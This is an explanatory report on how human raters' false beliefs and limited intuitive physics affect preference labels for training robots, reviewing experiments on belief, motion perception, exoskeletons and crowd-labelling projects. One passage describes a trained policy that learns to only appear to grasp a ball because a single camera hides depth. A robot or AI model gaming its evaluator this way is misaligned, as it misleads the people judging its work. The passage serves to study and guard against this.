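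To put the three games on one scale, the researchers measured how far each participant's routes lay from the two calculated ones. They used dynamic time warping, a distance that first stretches two paths so that their matching parts line up. The score was

score = (distance from firm-ground route + 125 − distance from slippery-ground route) / 2

where 125 is the distance between a straight path and one that hugs the perimeter. Someone whose routes average 100 from the firm-ground route and 30 from the slippery-ground route scores 97.5, and someone with the distances reversed scores 27.5. A high score therefore means feedback that suits slippery ground. The researchers then converted the scores to standard deviations.

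### How much of the effect passes through belief

Comparing the two groups shows whether the message changed the feedback, but not whether it did so by changing what people believed about the ground. Causal mediation analysis is meant to separate the part of the effect due to the change in belief from the rest.

The indirect effect is the part of the message's effect on feedback that passes through belief. It equals how far the message moved people's ratings of the risk of slipping, multiplied by how much feedback varied with those ratings among people who had read the same message. The direct effect is the remainder, the difference in feedback between people who read different messages but rated the risk equally.

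| Effect, in standard deviations | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring message on slip rating | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Feedback score per unit of slip rating | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect (95% interval) | −0.593 (−0.920 to −0.292) | −0.327 (−0.547 to −0.149) |
| Direct effect | −0.475 | −0.662 |

The minus signs mean that people who read the reassuring message saw less risk and gave less cautious feedback than people who read the warning. Neither interval includes zero. Shaheen and colleagues calculated the intervals by drawing 20,000 random pairs of values for the two numbers, spread according to the uncertainty in each, and multiplying each pair.

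The indirect and direct effects add up to about one standard deviation on each background, which is large. Belief, as measured by the slip rating, accounts for a little over half of the total on grass and about a third on ice. This difference may be due to chance, since the interval for the difference between the indirect effects runs from −0.641 to 0.102.

The type of feedback made no detectable difference. Comparisons, corrections and obstacles all shifted with the message and with the slip rating, so a team that suspects its raters of a false belief probably can't avoid its effects by changing the format. The three formats may still differ in how vulnerable they are. Shaheen and colleagues analysed each background separately, with roughly a hundred people in each analysis, and could have missed a modest difference.

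### Belief or obedience

The estimate of the total effect is trustworthy because the researchers randomised the message. Dividing that effect into direct and indirect effects needs further assumptions, because they did not randomise the slip rating. People who rate a slip as likely may be cautious people who would take a detour on any ground, and the analysis would then mistake some of the effect of their caution for an effect of their beliefs. Shaheen and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting for the ratings and routes that participants gave before the message.

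Participants may also have done what they thought the experimenters wanted. To discourage this, the researchers wrote the messages as descriptions of the ground and avoided telling anyone which path to choose. But "Relax" and "BE CAREFUL!" come close to advice, and a participant could follow them without forming any belief about the tiles. If some participants did this, we would expect the direct effect.

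A rough measure of belief could also produce this result. The slip rating was a single five-point question about a single plan. Two people can both answer "4" while one is far more worried about falling, and the analysis counts any effect of that difference as direct. One way to tell obedience from belief would be to warn people that the ground is slippery but slopes *away* from the cliffs. Participants who thought about the physics would be willing to walk along the edge, while those responding to the tone of the warning would still avoid it.

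Even if all of the direct effect came from obedience, the indirect effect would remain. I think the limits of the setting matter more. The messages gave people one drastic fact, while a lay rater of a robot arm is likely to be slightly wrong about many things, some of them hard to put into words. The participants also had no reason to doubt the message. Elfie never crossed the ground, so there was no fact about it that they could get wrong, and a detour was the sensible choice for anyone who had read the warning. The experiment shows that raters' beliefs affect their labels, but it doesn't show how people come to hold false beliefs.

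### A competent car and a crashing car

Dandekar and colleagues instead changed what raters believed about the agent's ability. Before the rating task, some participants saw a self-driving car drive competently, others saw one crash, and a third group saw neither. Everyone then compared clips of legal driving. A legal manoeuvre can still be a bad idea for a poor driver, so raters' opinions of the car could affect their comparisons.

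The researchers recruited 259 people and kept 146. The final analysis covered 138 of them and used only answers they had marked as extremely confident. The two primed groups gave different preferences (p = 0.015). If the priming had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise about 1.5% of the time. If the 138 people were spread evenly over three groups and the test was an ordinary two-sided comparison of averages, the gap would be about half a standard deviation, which is a moderate effect for a short introduction to a car.

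Keeping only the confident answers may have biased the comparison. Hesitant answers are closer to random and dilute any real effect, which is a reason to drop them, but participants stated their confidence after the priming, so the priming could have influenced which answers were kept. Suppose each group gives 100 answers, half favouring the cautious clip and half the bold one. Suppose also that people who saw the crash are extremely confident in all 50 of their cautious choices but in only 25 of their bold ones. Then 67% of their remaining answers are cautious, against 50% in a group that is equally confident about both, although the priming hasn't changed a single choice. Comparing all the answers would check for this. It would also be closer to what most labelling projects do, since they train on hesitant answers too.

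Neither primed group differed significantly from the unprimed one. The priming could still have had an effect, because the unprimed group may well have fallen between the other two. If it lay exactly halfway, it would be a quarter of a standard deviation from each, and an experiment with 46 people per group would detect a gap that small only about one time in five. But we can't tell from this study whether people normally start out thinking of a self-driving car as competent or as liable to crash.

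No one appears to have published a replication of either experiment by early December 2026. The most similar study is an earlier one, *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), in which online workers trained a virtual dog to walk to a target quickly without stepping on certain tiles. The researchers told the workers that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed them examples. In two training rounds the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the same acceptable but roundabout route, and the researchers compared the scores workers gave its first step.

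On a scale from −50 to 50, workers with a bad dog gave that step an average score of 9.8, while those with an alright dog gave it −18.3 and those with a good dog gave it −10.8. The scores for the bad dog differed reliably from the other two, which did not differ reliably from each other. The workers seem to have been scoring improvement, so they scored the step positively on average when it was progress for a bad dog and negatively when the dog was better.

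None of these workers was mistaken about the dog. Their scores changed because they compared each step with what they had come to expect. This matters for a project that pools scores from people who have watched different versions of an agent. Asking raters to compare two moves from the same position helps, because the same expectation applies to both. But Dandekar and colleagues' priming could still affect the comparison by changing what the rater thinks the agent will manage after each move.

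### What people believe about real robots

Both experiments gave raters the belief, so neither measures how often people hold false beliefs about a real robot on their own. Measuring that requires a survey. In *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures*, Nakajima (2026) showed robot videos to 9,341 people in six countries, with quotas for age, gender and education. Some saw the videos without explanation. Roboticists who had worked on each demonstration helped set the correct answers about what the robot could do.

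People who saw no explanation correctly judged whether the robot could do the same task outside the laboratory 46.1% of the time, and overestimated the robot 43.5% of the time. They correctly identified which other tasks it could do 27.9% of the time, and overestimated it 35.0% of the time. Nakajima calls these rates worse than guessing. That seems too harsh for the second question, because participants could apparently select more than one task, and ticking tasks at random would produce a fully correct list less than a third of the time.

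They also struggled to tell whether a person was controlling the robot remotely, with 52.4% of answers correct. When the robot was acting on its own, most answers wrongly credited its behaviour to a hidden operator.

False beliefs about robots are therefore common, at least for these videos, which all came from the institute where Nakajima worked at the time. Nakajima didn't ask anyone to say which behaviour was better, so the two experiments are needed to connect these beliefs to labels. But participants in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) asked for details of a robot's strength, dexterity and sensing when the researchers invited them to say what else they wanted to know. Some lay raters would evidently notice what they don't know, and say so, if a labelling project gave them the chance.

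### Whether watching the agent corrects the belief

In labelling projects, unlike in the Elfie game, raters usually see what the agent does. If they see a robot keep walking safely past a drop, they may stop worrying about the drop. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters the agent's real behaviour, and their priming results suggest that seeing a car drive can change how people judge it.

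Shaheen and colleagues are less hopeful, because a nervous user may stop the agent from ever trying the action that would prove the user wrong. They also cite Paul Slovic's 1987 work on risk perception for the view that beliefs about danger often resist contrary evidence, and suggest that people may explain away a surprising outcome. They leave these possibilities to future research.

The yard example gives some idea of how many safe crossings a rater might need to see before changing their mind. Suppose a rater thinks it 90% likely that the ground is slippery, with a fall on one edge step in three, and 10% likely that it is firm. With the points used in that example, the short path looks better only when the probability of slippery ground drops below about 6.6%. A safe crossing is certain on firm ground but has only a 4/9 chance on slippery ground, so each one multiplies the odds of slippery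 ground by 4/9. The odds start at 9 to 1 and fall to 4 to 1 after one crossing. The rater needs to see six safe crossings in a row before choosing the short path, assuming they reason perfectly and never dismiss a safe crossing as luck.

Those six crossings may never happen. If a rater who fears the ledge rewards detours, the robot learns to take them, and clips of the ledge become rare. The opposite error is easier to correct. A rater who wrongly believes the ground is firm sends the robot along the edge, and a single fall is enough to reveal the mistake. Watching clips should therefore correct overconfidence sooner than needless fear, provided that the clips include the failures, which demonstration videos often leave out.

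Most direct evidence on how people's ideas of a robot change comes from people who control one. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) had ten people, all with technical backgrounds, steer a robot arm by moving a finger in front of a webcam. Software made the arm drift steadily in one direction, which participants had to learn to correct for. In one condition they practised alone. In the other, the robot altered their commands to teach them about the drift, at first by exaggerating it. Participants' commands were closer to ideal when the robot taught them (p = 0.001), but the evidence that they improved faster was weaker (p = 0.098).

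An operator knows what command they gave, so they can learn about the arm from any gap between the command and the motion. But a rater who sees the arm veer left can't tell whether it drifted or the policy steered it left. Tian and colleagues also simulated a learner who ignores small discrepancies. With the robot arm, the teaching robot had to keep intervening because this learner never corrected its remaining errors on its own. If real raters are like this, watching would correct their gross errors but not their modest ones.

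A study of the effect of watching would also need a comparison group that sees nothing new, because feedback can change anyway. In Shaheen and colleagues' experiment, feedback on the icy background was 0.17 standard deviations less cautious in the third game than in the first, although Elfie hadn't moved in between.

Nakajima's survey tested, less directly, whether explanations attached to some videos help people judge later ones. Part of the sample saw text that disclosed any remote control or computer-generated footage and pointed out the visual clues. While the text was on screen, it raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on where the robot could work and by 1.2 points on what it could do. Everyone then watched three more videos without any text. People who had read the disclosures were still about three points better at recognising remote control and generated footage, but their advantage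 on the other two questions had shrunk to 0.8 and 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from zero. They had learned to spot these techniques but apparently had not changed what they expected of robots in general. Nakajima concludes that disclosures need repeating to change these wider expectations.

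## What people can perceive about motion, force and effort

Even a rater with accurate beliefs about robots in general has to work out forces, loads and effort from the positions and speeds shown in the video. Psychologists who study this ability call it intuitive physics, meaning the understanding of the physical world that people have without training in physics.

### Falling and curving objects

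*Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* (Vicovaro, 2023) reviews decades of experiments on people's intuitions about physics, many of which found common errors. If a moving carrier lets go of a ball, about half of people say the ball will fall straight down. It actually keeps moving forward as it falls, so it follows a curve. People also act on this mistake. When experimenters asked participants to walk in a straight line and drop a ball onto a target, about half let go directly above the target and missed.

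Watching the motion corrects some of these errors. In a classic problem, people predict which way a ball will go when it leaves a curved tube. The ball travels straight once the tube stops pushing it sideways, but many people think it will keep curving. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, found that adults chose the right path more often when they saw the ball move than when they saw still pictures. Proffitt and Kaiser (1991), in *Observer Properties for Understanding Dynamical Displays*, describe a similar result for a pendulum whose string breaks at the top of its swing. The weight is motionless at that instant, so it drops straight down. People who get this wrong on paper usually draw a curved fall, but people recognise the correct path when they watch an animation. Proffitt and Kaiser think the animation helps because the swing and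 the fall happen one after the other, so the viewer can think about them separately.

Imagining an action can also help people reason about physical events. In studies that Vicovaro reviews, people predicted the surface of the liquid in a tilted glass more accurately when they imagined tilting the glass themselves. People who had got a friction problem wrong in the abstract also reasoned correctly about it when they imagined pushing the object.

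People make other errors even when the scene is realistic. When people watched life-size simulations of spheres falling about two metres, they accepted impossibly high speeds as natural for wooden spheres and impossibly low ones for polystyrene. Another group watched animations of a ball rolling down a curved ramp. Most preferred one in which the ball's speed depended on how steep the ramp was at that point, though the speed really depends on how far the ball has descended. Vicovaro suggests that people generalise too far from handling objects. A heavy ball presses harder on the hand, so they expect it to fall much faster. A rater who expects this could mark down a robot simulation that models gravity correctly.

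### Knots that look strong

Some psychologists blame the classic errors on artificial tasks and sparse drawings. In *Tangled Physics*, Croom and Firestone (2024) tested whether errors would persist with a familiar object, the knot. They used four knots that join two pieces of string, which from strongest to weakest are the reef, granny, thief and grief knots. The four look alike, and some differ only in the position of one strand, but a reef knot withstands many times more force than a grief knot. Participants saw two knots at a time and picked the one they thought was less likely to come undone if someone pulled the long ends.

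| What participants saw | Participants analysed | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 49 | 42.1% |
| Computer renderings | 50 | 44.8% |
| Videos they could scroll to turn the knot | 84 | 49.6% |
| Photographs with diagrams of the strands | 96 | 36.9% |

The result for videos was indistinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing, and the other three were reliably worse. Participants understood the question, since all those in the table correctly chose a very secure knot over loosely woven strings whenever that pair came up.

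In the experiment with photographs, each participant saw the reef and grief knots together 24 times and on average gave the same answer nearly nine times in ten, so they weren't guessing either. Nobody produced the correct order. At least 72% of participants ranked the grief knot, which is the weakest, above the reef knot, which is the strongest, so a majority vote would have made the same mistake.

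Croom and Firestone then tested whether people could see how the strands crossed by asking a new group to match each photograph to one of four diagrams. They answered correctly 92.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. So people perceived the knots' structure accurately but couldn't judge the knots' strength from it. The same could happen with a robot's grasp, where a rater might see the fingers clearly and still not know whether the grip will hold. The participants were ordinary online recruits, so the study doesn't show whether sailors would do better, or whether a few minutes of pulling on real knots would be enough to teach someone.

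### Moving points and extended bodies

People can also misjudge how a single rigid object moves. *Understanding natural dynamics* (Proffitt and Gilden, 1989) proposes a distinction that predicts when they will. In particle motion, a viewer needs to follow only the object's centre of mass. In extended-body motion, the object's shape, orientation, rotation or distribution of mass also affects what happens. The same object can move in either way. A dropped top falls the same way whether or not it is spinning, but a top balanced on its tip stays up only if it spins.

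People judge particle motion fairly well when they can watch it, but they judge extended-body motion badly. Proffitt and Gilden propose that people can use only one kind of information at a time, so they do badly when the right answer combines several.

Rolling wheels are a good example. If a wheel rolls down a ramp without slipping, its acceleration is

acceleration = g × sin(angle of ramp) / (1 + k)

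where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures how far the wheel's mass lies from its centre relative to its radius. For a solid disc k is 0.5, and for a thin hoop it is 1. The wheel's total mass and radius don't appear in the formula, so a large, heavy disc and a small, light one arrive together, while a hoop takes about 15% longer than either. When experimenters showed people pairs of wheels, they were unsure whether mass and radius mattered, but most agreed that the distribution of mass did not.

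Proffitt, Kaiser and Whelan (1990), in *Understanding wheel dynamics*, found similar misunderstandings among bicycle racers and high-school physics teachers. The teachers could solve the problems given time and writing materials, but their immediate answers were no better than the students'. An engineer who labels short clips quickly may have the same trouble, even if they could calculate the right answer.

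Animation helps people much less when they judge a spinning object that changes shape. Proffitt and Kaiser describe an experiment in which people watched animations of a spinning satellite opening its solar panels. Opening the panels should slow the spin, just as extending both arms slows a spinning skater. Viewers rejected animations in which the satellite stopped or reversed, but it looked natural to them when the satellite kept the same speed or even sped up. Kaiser, Proffitt and colleagues (1992), in *Influence of animation on dynamical judgments*, concluded that animation leads to accurate intuitions only when one dimension of information matters.

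People often use rules of thumb to judge motion. Gilden and Proffitt (1989), in *Understanding collision dynamics*, asked people which of two colliding objects was heavier and found that they relied on two rules: an object that bounces back is lighter than the one it hit, and the object that moves faster after the collision is lighter. Suppose a ball hits a stationary ball twice its mass head-on, and no energy is lost. The lighter ball bounces back at a third of its original speed, and the heavier one moves off at two-thirds of that speed, so only the bounce rule gives the right answer. Proffitt and Kaiser report that accuracy falls to chance when the rules conflict. Gilden (1991), in *On the Origins of Dynamical Awareness*, argues more generally that people's impressions of quantities such as mass follow simple features of the visible motion and often don't match the true values.

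### Judging a jointed arm

For a robot arm, the distinction separates questions about where things went from questions about load. A rater can follow a single point to tell whether the hand reached the bin or which hand took the shorter route, but joint strain depends on the whole arm. Ignoring gravity and the arm's own weight, a small load held twice as far from the shoulder takes four times the torque to swing with the same angular acceleration. Folding the elbow during the movement changes the load on the shoulder, much as closing the panels changes the satellite's resistance to turning. The robot is harder to judge than the satellite because its motors can speed it up or slow it down in any posture. Two arms can therefore make the same visible movement while carrying very different loads.

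That is an extrapolation from wheels and satellites, and one experiment on a jointed arm gives a more hopeful result. West, Huber and Hogan (2022), in *Role of path information in visual perception of joint stiffness*, analysed ratings from 40 people, ten of them from an earlier study. They watched a simulated two-link arm, drawn as a stick figure, whose elbow had one of six stiffness values. They rated the arm's stiffness, or how strongly it would resist a push, from 1 to 7. Participants got no examples or feedback, but their ratings rose with the true stiffness, which on average accounted for 55% of the variation in a person's ratings. Some people did far better than others.

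Three of the four groups saw the arm follow its normal paths at unnatural speeds, which made no detectable difference to their accuracy. In a second experiment, ten people watched an arm whose path and stiffness never changed, while its speed along the path followed one of four patterns. They rated the original, smoother motion as less stiff than the altered versions. Since the path was always the same, they apparently relied on the speed pattern, which was unrelated to stiffness.

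Untrained viewers can therefore sometimes perceive a hidden property of a joint. But in this simulation, a stiffer elbow visibly changed the arm's path, and the researchers had modelled the arm's proportions and control on a human's. If an industrial robot's controller holds the hand to a planned path, changes in stiffness may not visibly alter that path. West and colleagues think viewers may have drawn on knowledge of how their own arms move, which would be less useful for judging a machine built differently.

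### Whether it helps to have done the movement

If people use their own bodies to interpret what they see, practising a movement should make them better at judging it. Raab and Araújo (2019), in *Embodied Cognition With and Without Mental Representations*, describe an experiment by Casile and Giese that tested this by teaching people to walk with an unusual timing between arms and legs. The learners wore blindfolds, so they never saw the movement. Afterwards they were better at recognising it in displays of moving dots, especially those who had learned it well.

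Studies of working gymnastics judges give mixed results. Pizzera (2012) had 58 judges rate videos of 31 gymnasts performing a skill on the balance beam. Judges who could perform the skill themselves judged it better than those who couldn't. According to Raab and Araújo, general experience of doing, watching or judging gymnastics didn't improve predictions of who would judge well.

*Gaze Behavior of Referees in Sport* (Ziv, Lidor and colleagues, 2020) summarises a later study in which Pizzera and colleagues tested 35 judges on videos of a vault lasting about four seconds. This time, judges with motor experience looked more at the gymnasts' legs but did not judge better. The 15 judges with higher licences outperformed the 20 with lower ones. Practice may explain this difference, since judges with higher licences usually have more of it, but better judges may also be the ones who earn higher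 licences.

The benefit may depend on the movement, since each study used a single skill, or the smaller study may have missed it. The researchers could not choose who had motor experience in either study. A judge who can still perform on the beam may also be younger or have had better coaching, and either difference could affect the ratings.

Albergoni, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *Sensorimotor expertise influences perceptual weight judgments during observation of a sport-specific gesture*, studied a quantity closer to motor torque. They filmed a powerlifter doing deadlifts, which involve lifting a barbell from the floor until standing upright. He lifted 80%, 90% and 100% of his maximum, which was 210 kg that day. The researchers covered the weights and blurred his face. They showed 48 clips to 18 powerlifters, 15 people who trained in CrossFit (which includes some weightlifting) and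 23 people with no weightlifting experience. After each clip, participants were asked whether he had lifted a stated percentage of his maximum, and answered yes or no.

At 80% of the lifter's maximum, the median powerlifter was right 87.5% of the time, compared with 75% for the inexperienced group. At 90%, the figures were 58.3% and 41.7%; guessing would give 50%. The CrossFit group didn't differ reliably from either. At the full weight, the three groups did about equally well because the lifter's trembling made his effort obvious. Everyone had trouble telling 90% from 80%, but even the inexperienced group could nearly always tell that the 90% lift was not his maximum.

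Lay raters can evidently recognise extreme effort in another person, while recognising smaller differences takes experience. A robot's motor can approach its limit without trembling, so raters may lack the easiest cue. The study also cannot separate the effect of performing deadlifts from that of watching them, because the powerlifters had presumably seen many, while nobody in the inexperienced group reported having watched one before. Among the lifters, those with more years of practice or heavier personal bests were not reliably more accurate.

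*Professional Experience Moderates Behavioral Performance and Sensorimotor-Related Cortical Activity During Scoring Decision-Making* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared aerobic gymnastics judges with different levels of judging experience. It tested 23 judges with international qualifications and 26 with a lower Chinese national qualification. Each judge scored 60 three-second clips from 0 to 10, once for the difficulty of the movement and once for its execution. A panel of three other international judges had supplied the reference scores. A difficulty score counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, while an execution score could be one point off.

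The international judges were right on 64.4% of difficulty scores and 53.9% of execution scores, compared with 54.4% and 45.8% for the less experienced judges. When the researchers instead measured the size of each error, the gap between the groups was larger for execution, which depends more on continuous qualities such as control and stability.

These differences could have several causes. The international judges had officiated for 14.5 years on average and the others for two, but they were also older (40 against 26 on average). The international judges came from the same professional community as the reference panel, so they may have matched its scores partly by sharing its conventions. The researchers had also dropped every clip on which the panel disagreed. Even with these advantages, the international judges missed the execution score by more than a point, or ran out of time, on almost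 half the clips. Even specialists seem unable to judge quality reliably from three seconds of video.

Yin and colleagues also recorded activity over brain areas involved in movement and touch. This activity was higher in the international judges when they scored execution and in the less experienced judges when they scored difficulty. This fits the idea that judges use their own sense of movement, but the study did not compare judges who could perform the routines with judges who couldn't.

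### Wearing the machine

Someone who wears an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps the body move, can feel its forces directly. Engineers often design these devices to reduce metabolic rate, the energy the body uses per second. *Can humans perceive the metabolic benefit provided by augmentative exoskeletons?* (Medrano, Thomas and Rouse, 2022) tested whether wearers notice this reduction.

Ten people walked on a treadmill with a powered exoskeleton on each ankle. Every two minutes, software changed the timing, strength and duration of the exoskeletons' push, while a mask measured their breath to estimate metabolic rate. Participants signalled with a thumb up or down whether they were exerting themselves more than in the previous two minutes. Most gave about 100 answers over several days.

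From these answers the researchers estimated each person's just noticeable difference, the smallest change that the person would judge correctly 75% of the time. They fitted the curve

P("higher") = 0.02 + 0.96 / (1 + exp(−βx))

where x is the percentage change in metabolic rate and β is the wearer's sensitivity. The 0.02 allows for occasional slips. Setting the probability to 75% gives a just noticeable difference of about 1.155/β.

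The average threshold was 22.7%, more than twice the 9.6% saving that exoskeletons in published studies had typically achieved. At a 9.6% saving, the curve for an average wearer gives a 61% chance of a correct answer. Individual thresholds ranged from 6.4% to 69.9%, so at the same saving the most sensitive person would be right about 84% of the time and the least sensitive about 54%. Hours of endurance exercise, years of athletic activity and body mass index didn't reliably predict who was sensitive.

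People have no single sense for metabolic rate. Medrano and colleagues cite research suggesting that they form an overall impression of exertion from signals such as heart rate and muscle strain. An exoskeleton changes several of these signals at once, and its push on the leg may feel helpful or annoying regardless of its effect on energy use. After a change in assistance, metabolic rate takes about 42 seconds to get most of the way to its new level, so the wearer has to compare a gradual change with a memory of the previous setting. In an earlier cycling study, people noticed changes of roughly 10%, possibly because they could feel the resistance of the pedals in their muscles.

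The body may still respond to energy savings that the wearer can't report. Medrano and colleagues cite experiments in which people adjusted their walk to save as little as about 5% of their energy. The way wearers walk could therefore tell a developer something that their ratings wouldn't.

The 22.7% figure is uncertain. Perception experiments usually need about 300 answers per person, and the exoskeleton couldn't produce changes large enough to determine the highest thresholds. Participants only compared one powered setting with another, so the study didn't directly test whether they would notice the benefit over walking without the device. They might notice a saving more easily after hours of use than after two minutes.

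The curve also assumes that wearers have no overall tendency to answer "higher" or "lower". If a firm push makes most wearers feel they are working less when they are using more energy, a developer would have to measure their breath to find the mistake.

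## Robot and game projects that used untrained labellers

A project that hires lay raters can overcome some of these limits by telling them which visible things to look for, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. Most of their labels came from contractors who did not know the simulated robots or the learning algorithm and spent three to five seconds on a typical pair of clips.

### Instructions in place of knowledge

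The contractors had to judge how well robots with unusual bodies were moving. The Hopper is a single leg that moves by jumping. The researchers told contractors that its "center" was the joint nearest the pointy end, and that they should prefer the clip in which this joint moved further to the right. If the clips were roughly tied, they were to choose the one in which the joint was higher. For the Walker, the centre was the joint where three limbs meet. For the Ant, standing upright came first and speed second. For a reaching task, the written instructions were to prefer the clip in which a green dot on the arm stayed closer to a red one. A clip in which the green dot was near for a while and then far was to be rated worse than one in which it stayed at a middling distance throughout.

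Under these rules, a contractor mostly has to follow one point across a screen, and people judge that kind of motion fairly well. The researchers had supplied both the model of the body and the goal, so the results show how well laypeople apply a rule but very little about what they would have preferred without one.

Christiano and colleagues also removed the standard tasks' penalty for large torques, because a person watching the video can't see torque. That was sensible for an experiment on learning from human labels, but it meant the experiment didn't test whether labels could replace a reward that includes joint strain, which the owner of the can-moving robot arm would need.

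For the Atari games, contractors first had to play the game for five minutes, since short clips often don't show a newcomer what a game is about. They also got a line or two describing good and bad play, such as shooting enemy ships and not getting shot. They were to judge only what happened in the clip and ignore how many lives the player had left. The researchers blacked out the score so the contractors couldn't use it to judge the clips.

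Contractors could click "can't tell" if a clip in a pair confused them, though for the games the researchers asked them to do this as little as possible. The researchers left those pairs out of the training data, so the reward model was trained on fewer guesses, but the option only helps when raters know they are confused.

### How the contractors' labels compared with perfect ones

To measure the effect of human error, Christiano and colleagues also trained agents on synthetic labels, which software produced by always picking whichever of the two clips had the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, so in the worst case 700 human labels were as useful as 350 synthetic ones. On the games, 5,500 human labels often did about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones.

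These comparisons are rough. Each human result comes from a single training run, while the synthetic results average three or five. An author labelled two of the eight robot tasks because time was short. The researchers also mention causes of the shortfall on the games that are unrelated to what contractors knew. Contractors on the same run were inconsistent with each other, and they worked at an uneven pace, which can concentrate the labels in a narrow part of the game.

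The agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level of Qbert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its cubes and avoiding enemies. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short Qbert clips, like the 1.7-second ones they used, are confusing and hard to evaluate.

On two other tasks, human labels did better than the programmed alternative. The Ant learned more from human labels than from the same number of synthetic ones, apparently because the contractors had been told to favour an upright robot. The programmed reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that acts at random rarely passes a car, so it can learn little from the score. Contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their labels did better than one trained on the game's score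 by a similar algorithm.

Christiano and colleagues also taught the Hopper to do backflips and another robot to run on one leg. They gave the feedback for these tasks themselves, so the paper's best-known results don't show what lay raters can do.

Instructing raters doesn't help if the camera hides what they need to see. Lang and Forré give the example of a simulated hand that only seemed to grasp a ball. A single camera gives poor information about depth, so a hand held between the camera and the ball can look as if it has closed around the ball. A roboticist watching from the same angle could also be fooled. Training makes the problem worse because the policy is rewarded for appearing to grasp the ball, which is easier than grasping it. A second camera or a contact sensor would show that the hand isn't holding the ball.

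### A hundred workers and a written rule

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger labelling project for *Uni-RLHF*. They paid about 100 workers aged 18 to 45, from many professions, none with experience in robotics or reinforcement learning. For most tasks, the workers compared 2,000 pairs of clips. The clips came from existing datasets, so the labels couldn't change which clips came next.

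Before collecting most of the labels, the researchers tested three ways of preparing workers, using a simulated car turning left at a junction. They labelled 300 segments themselves as a reference, and five crowd workers then labelled 100 each under three conditions. In the first, workers saw only a description of the task. In the second, they also saw five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. The third added a filter that checked workers against a small set of expert labels and discarded work below a threshold. Agreement with the experts rose with each condition and reached 98% in the third.

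That figure is impressive, but the task was easy for laypeople because the description gave a ranked rule that doesn't depend on how the car works or what it might do after the clip. A car that reaches the finish line beats one that doesn't, and a car that stays on the road beats one that crashes or leaves it. If neither test decides it, the faster car wins, unless the speeds differ by less than 0.2 metres per second. Only speed is hard to judge. If the clips ran in real time, a difference of 0.2 metres per second would put one car about 0.7 metres further along by the end.

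The last stage also raises agreement with the experts even if no worker improves, because it removes the workers who agree least. Suppose ten workers label equal numbers of clips, and five of them agree with the experts 95% of the time and five 75% of the time. Their overall agreement with the experts is 85%, and dropping everyone below 90% raises it to 95%. Filtering is still worth doing because it keeps bad labels out of the training data, though not mistakes that the experts share. But the gain from the worked examples is better evidence that laypeople can be taught, although the test involved only five people and one task.

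The instructions for the walking robots are less satisfactory. Yuan and colleagues told workers that the goal was to move as far right as possible "while minimizing energy costs". The detailed rules cover falling, slipping, abnormal walking and distance, but include no advice on how to recognise energy use in a video. Workers could ignore that part of the goal or guess from how strenuous the motion looked. Christiano and colleagues had dropped the torque penalty from the same family of robots for this reason.

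Workers who couldn't decide between two clips could choose "equal", but the instructions for comparisons offered no separate "can't tell" option. An "equal" label pushes the reward model towards giving both clips the same score, whereas a pair marked "can't tell" has no effect. When laypeople choose "equal" because they can't evaluate a difference between the clips, they therefore push the reward model towards giving that difference no value.

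### What the trained agents scored

Yuan and colleagues trained agents on three kinds of reward: a reward that engineers had designed by hand for each task, a reward model fitted to scripted labels, and a reward model fitted to the crowd's labels. Software generates scripted labels by picking the clip with the higher hand-designed reward.

| Task | Hand-designed reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
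|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, hopping and running robots (score) | 81.6 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| Ant robot in a maze (score) | 57.2 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| Robot hand with pen, door or hammer (score) | 59.4 | 55.4 | 54.1 |
| Driving on a straight road (success) | 71% | 55% | 62% |
| Turning left at a junction (success) | 53% | 52% | 70% |
| Avoiding a car that cuts in (success) | 85% | 81% | 80% |
| Breakout (game points) | 79.9 | 3.0 | 33.5 |
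| Qbert (game points) | 11,013 | 8,171 | 11,302 |

In the first three rows, the reward model is a transformer, a type of neural network suited to sequences, and scores run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert policy. The crowd's labels were about as useful as the scripted ones on these robot tasks. The two kinds of label also led to nearly equal scores on three further Atari games.

However, the comparison depends heavily on the learning algorithm. On one Hopper dataset, the same crowd labels scored 87.1 with a simple reward network and 22.7 with the transformer. With another training algorithm and the simple network, crowd labels scored 51.9 on the walking, hopping and running robots, while scripted labels scored 74.8. With the transformer, crowd labels scored 71.8 and scripted labels 63.3. Each figure is an average of only three runs. Such scores can show that lay labels are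 usable, but they are too unstable to show whether the labels are slightly better or worse than scripted ones.

The largest gain in driving came on the left turn, where the crowd's labels led to 70% success, against 53% for the hand-designed reward. That reward combines eight factors, while the rule the researchers gave the workers put reaching the finish line and avoiding a crash above everything else, which is presumably close to what a success rate measures. Most likely, the researchers' ranking was a better guide to success than their weighted formula, and the workers followed it faithfully.

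The Qbert result is harder to explain, because the crowd's labels worked well in a game where those from Christiano and colleagues' contractors had not. Clip length can't fully explain the difference, since the new clips lasted two seconds, barely longer than the old ones. The crowd workers practised for at least ten minutes instead of five. They labelled recordings of an already competent player, whereas the 2017 contractors compared clips of a beginner. They were also told to prefer the clip that scored more, and if the score was visible they could read it off the screen. Any of these factors might explain the better result, but no experiment has separated their effects.

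### Cleaning up labels without an expert

Expert labels are expensive, so some projects use software to look for bad labels. One method, RIME, treats a label as suspect if it differs sharply from what the reward model predicts. This works well when mistakes are random. But if raters make the same mistake often enough, the reward model learns it, and RIME begins to treat correct labels as suspect.

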